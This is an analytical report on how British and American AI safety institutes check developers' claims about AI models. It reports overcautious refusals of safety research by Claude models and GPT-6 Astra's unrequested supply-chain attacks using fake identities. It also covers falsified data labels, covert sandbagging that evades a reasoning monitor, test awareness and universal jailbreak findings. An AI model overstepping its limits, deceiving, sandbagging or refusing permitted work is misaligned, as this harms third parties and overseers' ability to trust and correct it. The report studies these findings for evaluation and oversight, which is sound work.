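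Anthropic estimates that productivity would have to rise about another tenfold, to around 40 times its starting level, before research speed doubled. On this simple model, that implies an elasticity of about 0.19 (40^0.19 ≈ 2), so the fourfold gain would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same gain would double research speed and reach the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which it does not state in its published argument.

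Anthropic also measured whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined many benchmark scores into a single index and divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. A result of 1 would mean no acceleration, and Anthropic got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the period. It attributed most of the acceleration to advances by human researchers. The people involved told it in interviews that AI had not helped much. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advances are sensitive.

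An institute could repeat the index calculation if it had all the scores, which cover about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To check the elasticity, it would need several years of records on experiments, staff time and computing use. To check why the models improved, it would need the dates of the main advances and logs showing how researchers used AI.

Outside researchers tried a more direct test by giving an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, although the testers had little time and the problem was unusually easy to check. This kind of test measures one contribution to research, but Anthropic's claim is about the pace of a whole company. Anthropic gave outside reviewers extra detail about the human advances. An institute with the same access could choose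 its own interviewees, but it would still rely partly on researchers' memories of how much the models had helped them.

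## Can the institutes check claims about safeguards and model behaviour?

Finding one universal jailbreak refutes a claim that safeguards hold, but failing to find one shows only that the attackers could not do so in the time they had. Suppose a team has the same small chance of success in every hour and needs *m* hours on average to find a jailbreak. The probability that it finds nothing in *T* hours is e^(−T/m), which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about three times *m*. A team that fails for 30 hours can therefore be fairly confident that the average is above 10 hours. But if the average is 20 hours, the team had a 22 per cent chance of finding nothing, and an equally skilled attacker with 100 hours would almost certainly succeed.

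The search for bad behaviour is similar. If testers see no case in *n* runs, the plausible upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so 500 clean runs still allow a rate of 0.6 per cent. But observing bad behaviour is less conclusive than finding a jailbreak. Testers can judge how dangerous a jailbreak is from its output, whereas a model that misbehaves in a simulation may do so because it has detected that nobody could get hurt.

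### The safeguard tests of 2025

Both institutes attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems in 2025, with unusually deep access. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguard systems, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and its internal safety monitoring models. Anthropic gave the two governments access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifier system that guards it. UK AISI said in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from this access. Testers who can see each layer can tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, so they can look for requests that one layer handles badly.

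CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first considered them useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's researchers then combined the vulnerabilities with a known hijacking method and took over another user's AI agent about half the time. The attack exposed a mistake that an evidence review might well have missed, because the company's own reasoning led to the wrong conclusion.

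UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August, mainly on biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and found a dozen or more weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-5. At Anthropic, government testers found several ways to get malicious instructions past Claude's protections, and a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection tools. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw.

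These accounts come largely from the companies' own blog posts. They show that the tests led to changes, but they do not give the number of attacks that failed or the weaknesses that remained.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have provided. A claim that a system has no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to believe, and it is more useful to measure how much work it takes to find one.

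UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model, which then complied with 98 per cent of harmful biology requests. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded 89 per cent of the time. UK AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

Two searches are weak evidence of a trend. In the simple model above, if both systems were equally hard to break, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5 per cent of the time. The type of attack is better evidence of progress, because the second expert had to invent something new.

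Safeguards also vary widely between models and between types of request. UK AISI's experts needed 30 minutes to get past one company's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten times as long to get past another's. On one model, they needed five hours for biology requests but only 10 minutes for another category. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the type of request.

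More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the next attack may need little expert time even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

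### What do the system cards of 2026 claim?

For some important 2026 models, institutes have published little that the public can compare with the developer's claims. If Charlie Maynard's account to the Business and Trade Committee was right, UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra are detailed enough to show what a check would involve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test behind this claim used a fixed set of hostile prompts. Another used automated attackers that adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt.

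OpenAI ran both tests without the filters that protect the public product. If an institute had attacked that product and failed, this would not have confirmed the result, because the filters might have blocked attacks that would have worked on the model alone. A successful attack would have got past both the filters and the model's trained refusals.

The fixed prompts also favour the newer model. Attacker models generated them to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This precaution is reasonable, but new human attackers would be a more demanding test.

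Gray Swan, a company, ran something close to a retest for prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be no more than about 3 per cent. Gray Swan estimated that chance at 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for Sol. Its result supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol, but the near-perfect figure depends on which attacks the tester uses.

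### Would a model sabotage safety research?

Claims about behaviour need a different type of test. UK AISI calls such testing "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capability, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when given the opportunity. In November 2025 the institute described tests of this kind on three Anthropic models.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety-related research. Their stated reasons included concern about the direction of the research and about taking part in their own training.

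The refusals weaken the reassuring result, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. They also create a problem for any company that wants to use these models for safety research. But an open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher notices it immediately.

UK AISI later ran its sabotage tests on GPT-6 Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did find some misconduct in the same model. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

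The two results are compatible. At Apollo's rate of 0.17 per cent, a test with 500 runs would find no cases about 43 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The scenarios also differed. When Apollo's instructions explained that inaccurate data could harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

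### The supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's most striking behavioural finding concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. In 2026, during cyber tests, including one run by UK AISI, AI agents attempted such attacks on real open-source projects. OpenAI noted that the instructions in UK AISI's test did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet.

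UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model received a difficult hacking exercise on which previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to its actions, so it could not reach any real system.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

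The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or the same proportions of a larger number of runs. Even with 48 runs each, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006.

Earlier results from the same evaluation, published in OpenAI's system card on 3 September, show that the rate depends heavily on the details of the test. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so it may have changed the scenarios or the way it counted attacks before publishing the 29.2 per cent figure on 28 September.

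Most of the attacks therefore occurred when the instructions were ambiguous. This is partly reassuring, because a developer can write clearer instructions. But in a sample of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra considered the limits of the task every time and still often went on to attack targets outside them.

Astra also tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases, while the two older models never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A tester who counted only requests for permission would have rated Astra the most careful of the three.

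### Why did OpenAI's tests favour Astra?

OpenAI described the model very differently in its *Safety overview* (2026), calling Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". The table below compares the main results as percentages of runs, where lower is better.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4 | 0 |
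| Looks for a way around a warning | OpenAI | 64 | 19 |
| Retries or bypasses a blocked action | OpenAI | 5 | 0 |
| Causes harm in simulated office work, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36 | 0.17 |
| Completes a supply-chain attack outside the task | UK AISI | 6.3 | 29.2 |

The first and last rows are the hardest to reconcile. Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and an opportunity to attack something it should have left alone, but they ranked the two models in opposite order. OpenAI planted weaknesses in the infrastructure around the exercise, whereas UK AISI's scenario involved the simulated internet and open-source developers. Because the opportunities differed, neither result shows that the other tester made a mistake.

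Skill may explain part of the difference. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a less capable model might attempt the attack and fail. UK AISI counted only completed attacks, so its figure reflects ability as well as willingness. But the institute also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

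Another possibility is that OpenAI fixed the behaviours it knew about without changing the model's underlying tendencies. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, made this criticism in comments quoted by the publication Transformer. He saw the sudden drops from high rates to almost zero as a sign of "whack-a-mole".

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument from OpenAI's own numbers. Astra's improvement was enormous in the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident but only two- to threefold in simulated office work. The post overstates this contrast. Without OpenAI's default instructions, the rate of harmful outcomes in office work fell more than fivefold, from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. The post also says less serious misbehaviour in coding tasks occurred at almost exactly the same rate in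 both models, but OpenAI reported 19.5 per cent for Sol and 13.6 per cent for Astra.

OpenAI says it did not design training exercises for the test with planted weaknesses. Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI presents the test as evidence that the effect of this training carried over to a new situation. UK AISI's result suggests that the effect did not carry over to every situation.

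The claim "better aligned" is also very broad. OpenAI's largest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had an AI monitor flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The test is good evidence about OpenAI's internal coding work, where serious misbehaviour was very rare for both models, but much weaker evidence about what Astra would do in an unusual situation with a strong temptation. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong commentary, objects to broad claims about alignment that rest on tests of everyday use.

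OpenAI published UK AISI's early findings in the system card. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. But Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. Socket is a security company with a commercial interest in such attacks, but anyone can compare the announcement with the system card.

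To clarify the disagreement, UK AISI could run OpenAI's test with the planted weaknesses on both models, and OpenAI could run UK AISI's supply-chain scenarios. If each reproduced the other's numbers, the conflict would come from the scenarios. The two could then vary one feature at a time, such as the type of target or the wording of the limits, until the ranking changed.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

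A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it is being judged, or worse because nothing real is at stake. A developer's reassuring result or an institute's alarming one can therefore be misleading.

UK AISI considers the main limitation of its supply-chain test to be that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on the real internet. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that makes this mistake could cause real harm while believing its attack was safe.

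The problem also affects OpenAI's evidence. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it recognised the tests, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

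OpenAI tested the simulation's realism by showing another model a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. The model picked the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, so the simulation was realistic but not perfect.

In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and in about half at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days with the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The same caution applies to its finding that Astra falsified data far less often than Sol.

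Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Testers may need to remove many small clues from a simulation before they can trust the behaviour they see.

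### Can testers trust what the model writes?

Most evidence about whether models recognise that they are being tested comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. UK AISI's and OpenAI's findings on this subject largely agree. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour, an unflattering claim about a new product.

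One sign of the problem is how well a model can control its own reasoning text when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. UK AISI found that Astra followed the instruction in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also found a large increase, from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, for reasoning of moderate length. The two sets of figures need not match, because control becomes harder as the reasoning gets longer.

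UK AISI also estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do more without writing its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. UK AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It did not directly test whether Astra could evade monitors, and it did not complete its tests of longer agent tasks.

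OpenAI tested evasion by instructing Astra to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

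Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, also matters for capability claims, because a rerun would not reveal it. A model that deliberately failed a developer's hacking test could fail the institute's copy in the same way, and the two scores would agree. There is little sign that models do this on their own. UK AISI said in its 2025 trends report that it had found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, and OpenAI's results come from a model following instructions.

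### A critique of the methods

Some UK AISI researchers have questioned how others study bad behaviour in AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues examined the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared research on scheming to 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

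The paper finds similar faults in research on scheming. Many studies lacked a control condition or a clear hypothesis, and some attributed beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence. A developer's report that its model blackmailed someone in 20 of 100 conversations could be accurate and still mean little if the developer had all but instructed the model to do it.

Parts of this argument have good replies. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, even if it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs. Researchers can also learn of a problem from anecdotes before anyone has designed a controlled test for it. Since the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked real organisations, the evidence no longer comes only from artificial scenarios.

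UK AISI's test of Astra meets some of the paper's standards. It had hundreds of runs, older models for comparison, and a second version of the instructions that showed how much the wording mattered. But it does not establish that Astra was scheming. A model with a hidden plan would have little reason to ask for permission in four out of five cases, and overeagerness to finish the task explains the results at least as well. UK AISI itself calls the attacks "unsanctioned", which doesn't imply a motive.

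## What may the institutes publish about what they find?

The public first learned of GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks from OpenAI's system card. UK AISI published its own account 25 days later and reported a much higher rate. An institute can also conclude that a developer's claim is wrong and publish nothing, and then outsiders may never learn that anyone checked.

### What the agreements leave open

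Public descriptions of the institutes' agreements with developers are brief. NIST's May 2026 announcement describes the purposes of CAISI's agreements and the role of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who give CAISI feedback. It does not mention publication, so readers cannot tell from it whether a developer can read a report in advance, ask for changes or stop its release.

The UK AI Safety Institute said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential because developers or others could use them to manipulate a test. The policy does not specify who decides that a result is too sensitive, or whether the developer has a say.

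The institute has often published more than this policy might suggest. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in November 2026, it disclosed the number of attempts, how long they took and which protections were off. It can be even more open when a test is already public. The 2024 policy paper describes how the institute repeated an academic study by Bianchi and colleagues of stereotypes in AI-generated images, which anyone with the prompts could also do. The institute used the original prompts on newer and more varied models, kept the first 12 images from each, and found that the bias persisted.

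When an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders usually cannot tell why. The institute may have found no problem, or it may have found one whose details would help attackers. The developer may have objected to publication, or the institute may never have tested the model.

### Who chooses the words?

An institute has most control over the wording of its own report, but politicians may describe the results very differently. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, which attributed the first phrase to the report in its headline. CAISI cautioned that the report did not assert any model's superiority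 "on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements had known limitations.

Readers can spot a failed claim most easily when the institute prints the claim next to its own result. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, so readers could see that it disagreed with Z.ai about how the model compared with Claude.

UK AISI has also published results that reflected badly on named American models, and arguably on its own precautions. In its July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute disclosed that it had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards.

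Two institutes writing a joint report have to agree on the wording, but their findings can still be clear. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks during their tests. Readers cannot tell from this finding whether Moonshot had claimed anything different. Readers of the 2024 joint reports also had to find the developer's claims elsewhere and make the comparison themselves.

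Developers choose how to word an institute's findings in their system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included UK AISI's early figures, but its launch announcement left them out. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview described a simulated attack on a corporate network by unnamed outside testers, who were probably UK AISI. Someone who read only that card could not have asked the testers whether they agreed with Anthropic's summary. A developer may well report a failure honestly, as OpenAI did with Astra, but readers still depend on it to include the result and explain the conditions fairly.

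Pooled results with the models unnamed are the least useful for checking claims. In its 2024 policy paper, UK AISI reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Readers can see the general trend but cannot check any developer's score. The institute's 2025 trends report is more frustrating, because it compares two companies' biological safeguards without naming either. If the company with the weaker safeguards had advertised them as strong, readers could not have known that the claim had failed.

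### The American halt

NIST had withheld test results before 2026. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST programme spent two days attacking several AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati and some other languages. NIST completed a report but never published it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.

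On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with developers. White House officials told it to remove the announcement while they completed the executive order on advanced AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, creating a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

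On 9 June the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI would keep testing models internally. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the White House statement it quoted neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* called the halt a pause, which fits the reported link to the order, but the Journal's sources feared for the centre's future.

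Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not see the government's assessment of its own model.

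CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 report on 8 July and the joint Kimi K3 report on 23 July.

On 4 August the White House presented the new review framework to leading AI companies but did not make the text public. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Testing these versions would give outsiders a better check on the released models if they could read the results.

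Nine days later Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI's reports had been blocked (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this subject and publish "as appropriate", and CAISI had included such findings in its 2025 DeepSeek report.

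On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Did CAISI really stop publishing?

The accounts are consistent if "publishing" refers to assessments of particular models, because CAISI has continued to issue general guidance. In October it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in releasing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document covers agents that undermine their operators' rules without being told to. On 24 November, after the Associated Press report, CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves people's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating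 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline.

Neither document assesses a model, but the October guidance draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards. Some of what CAISI learns therefore reaches the public as general advice, though readers cannot connect that advice to any developer's claim.

In November, neither NIST's page for the centre nor its list of AI news showed an assessment later than the Kimi K3 report. This is only moderate evidence that there was no later one, because the list also omits the GLM-5.2 report.

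The July reports are harder to explain. If the halt applied only until the order took effect, reports should have stopped in June and resumed around August. Instead, two appeared while agencies were still working on the framework, and assessments seem to have stopped once it was ready. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, which the Action Plan specifically told CAISI to evaluate. They may also have relaxed the instruction after Budd's letter, or found it awkward to hold back a report that CAISI had written with the British. None of this explains why assessments then seem to have stopped. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, so its secrecy would not obviously prevent further reports on Chinese ones.

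The two July reports also differ in how they present American models' scores. In the first, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with named American models, including Mythos Preview, and published their scores. In the second, the two institutes gave only an average for leading American models and did not name them. The difference could reflect a change of policy, the shorter format of the Kimi report, or a British preference.

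### What does secrecy protect?

Some of what the institutes know would be dangerous to publish. If testers find a universal jailbreak, publishing a full description would let anyone use it until the developer fixed the system. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that methods for bringing out a model's dangerous capabilities can also help people misuse it. Even results published without methods could show malicious groups which lines of research are promising.

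Publishing the questions would also spoil a test. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of 100 questions, and its developer then trains it on the answers to 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and about 32 of the other 80, so its score rises to about 52 per cent although it is no more capable.

Institutes also have reason to be discreet because developers can refuse to cooperate. A company that expects its trade secrets or unreleased products to appear in a government report may send a weaker version of its model, or none. The public would then get neither a test of the actual model nor a report on it. This risk is a good reason to protect the company's technical secrets, but a much weaker reason to protect its reputation. If developers could stop institutes from reporting claims that failed testing, the published results of voluntary testing would be mostly favorable.

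Thurnherr suggests that before the institutes share information with the international network of government AI institutes, they consider whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. She would share evaluation standards and software by default, and would normally withhold test results before a model's release. Results after release fall in between, and whether to share them depends partly on how detailed they are.

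Publication must pass a stricter version of her second test, because attackers can read what an institute publishes. But many developers' claims are already public, and an institute that confirms or rejects one often reveals little more. If Anthropic has announced that a model can find thousands of software flaws, an institute gives attackers few new ideas by reporting that 95 out of 100 sampled findings were genuine. Reporting that a supposedly secure model is easy to jailbreak is more dangerous. That danger justifies a delay while the developer works on a fix, but not permanent silence, particularly if the developer continues to advertise the safeguard.

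### Who can check the institutes?

Government testers make mistakes too. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same mathematics benchmark in 2024, Singapore's score was about six points too low because of faults in its set-up. The teams discovered this by sharing code and reading transcripts together. If Singapore had worked alone and published only its verdict, it could have wrongly accused Meta of exaggerating, and Meta would have had little to defend itself with.

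A short report can also hide errors an agent makes before its final answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. The booking could be correct even if the agent had made a huge mistake along the way. A reader who sees only the success rate cannot tell whether the institute noticed such mistakes.

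Selective publication can also mislead readers, even when every published result is correct. Suppose an institute checks 20 claims and four fail. If it publishes ten of the results, including only one failure, readers will see a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 20. The "select portion" that UK AISI publishes may be much more representative than this, but outsiders cannot judge without knowing about the unpublished tests. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many contradicted a developer.

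The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set standards. Publishing crash data works well partly because the data help very few criminals. A carmaker that designs for the crash test also tends to make a safer car, at least in that type of crash, whereas an AI developer that trains on leaked test questions may only raise its model's score. AI institutes therefore have a better case for keeping their questions secret than their conclusions.

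The secrecy of the American framework is harder to defend, because it extends to the rules themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argued that the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objected to burdensome regulation, also attacked the "behind-closed-doors" process. Outsiders could know which kinds of model the rules cover, who reviews them and whether any results will become public without learning how to evade a test. Publishing a precise hacking threshold, however, might help a developer stay just below it.

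### Publishing the verdict without the questions

An institute could publish a one-page record for every claim it checks. The record would quote the developer's claim and list the model version, number of attempts, token budget, scaffold, grader and safeguards in use. It would also give the institute's score with its margin of error, the difference the institute agreed in advance to tolerate, and the verdict. For a private set of hacking tasks, readers could learn that the developer reported 8 per cent and the institute measured 40 per cent, without seeing the tasks. Other experts could judge whether a larger token budget might explain the gap.

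CAISI has already done some of the groundwork. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide on making these evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Adopting the practices is voluntary, and guidance on reporting tests is of little use if an agency is not allowed to publish the report.

Some settings are themselves sensitive. For example, a prompt that makes a model far better at hacking is part of the elicitation method, but publishing it would help attackers. The institute could instead describe the prompt in general terms and give the exact text to the developer, which would need it to investigate the discrepancy.

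A record of this kind would not reveal broken tasks or bad marking, so someone outside the team would have to see the private material. Another institute could do this under the same security rules, and it would need to read only a sample. If it read 60 transcripts at random and found no marking errors, the plausible upper limit on the error rate would be about 5 per cent. It could also test the questions by running them on an open-weight model, without asking a developer for access. Thurnherr places detailed methods of this sort in her middle category, to be shared case by case, and warns that institutes that avoid all duplication may end up with the same blind spots.

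Software could reduce the need to hand over the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that scores models on "blind" datasets, which the people who submit the models cannot see. NIST also lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that lets people analyse data they cannot see. Neither project is a system for checking developers' safety claims. But if an institute put its hacking tasks on such a platform, outside researchers could score a model of their own and see whether the results made sense. They would still have to trust the platform to mark the answers correctly.

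An institute could also prove that it had not changed a test after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions and analysis plan before testing. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. A reviewer who later received the file could compute its hash and check that it matched the published one. This would have been useful for the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, because CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance but outsiders could not verify this. A hash cannot show whether the choice of benchmarks was fair.

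The simplest remedy for selective publication is a public list of completed evaluations, including those whose results remain secret. Each entry could give the developer, the type of claim and, if the result is withheld, a general reason why. If the model's existence was still secret, the institute could add the entry after the launch. The list would show how many results were withheld without revealing which claims had failed. Members of Congress or Parliament could also use it to ask about a particular report.

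## Do the institutes have the staff, money, computing power and secure facilities?

An institute needs money, skilled staff, computing power and a secure place to put the model to run a test, but publishing the verdict afterward costs little. UK AISI has several times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but both can afford the simplest reruns.

### Budgets

DSIT, the department that ran UK AISI until July 2026, allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The government may have changed these plans since moving the institute out of DSIT. If the plans stand and prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, the institute's budget will buy about 7 per cent less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

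Published figures for CAISI's funding differ. The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that. Transformer's figure includes money from a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that CAISI receives over two years.

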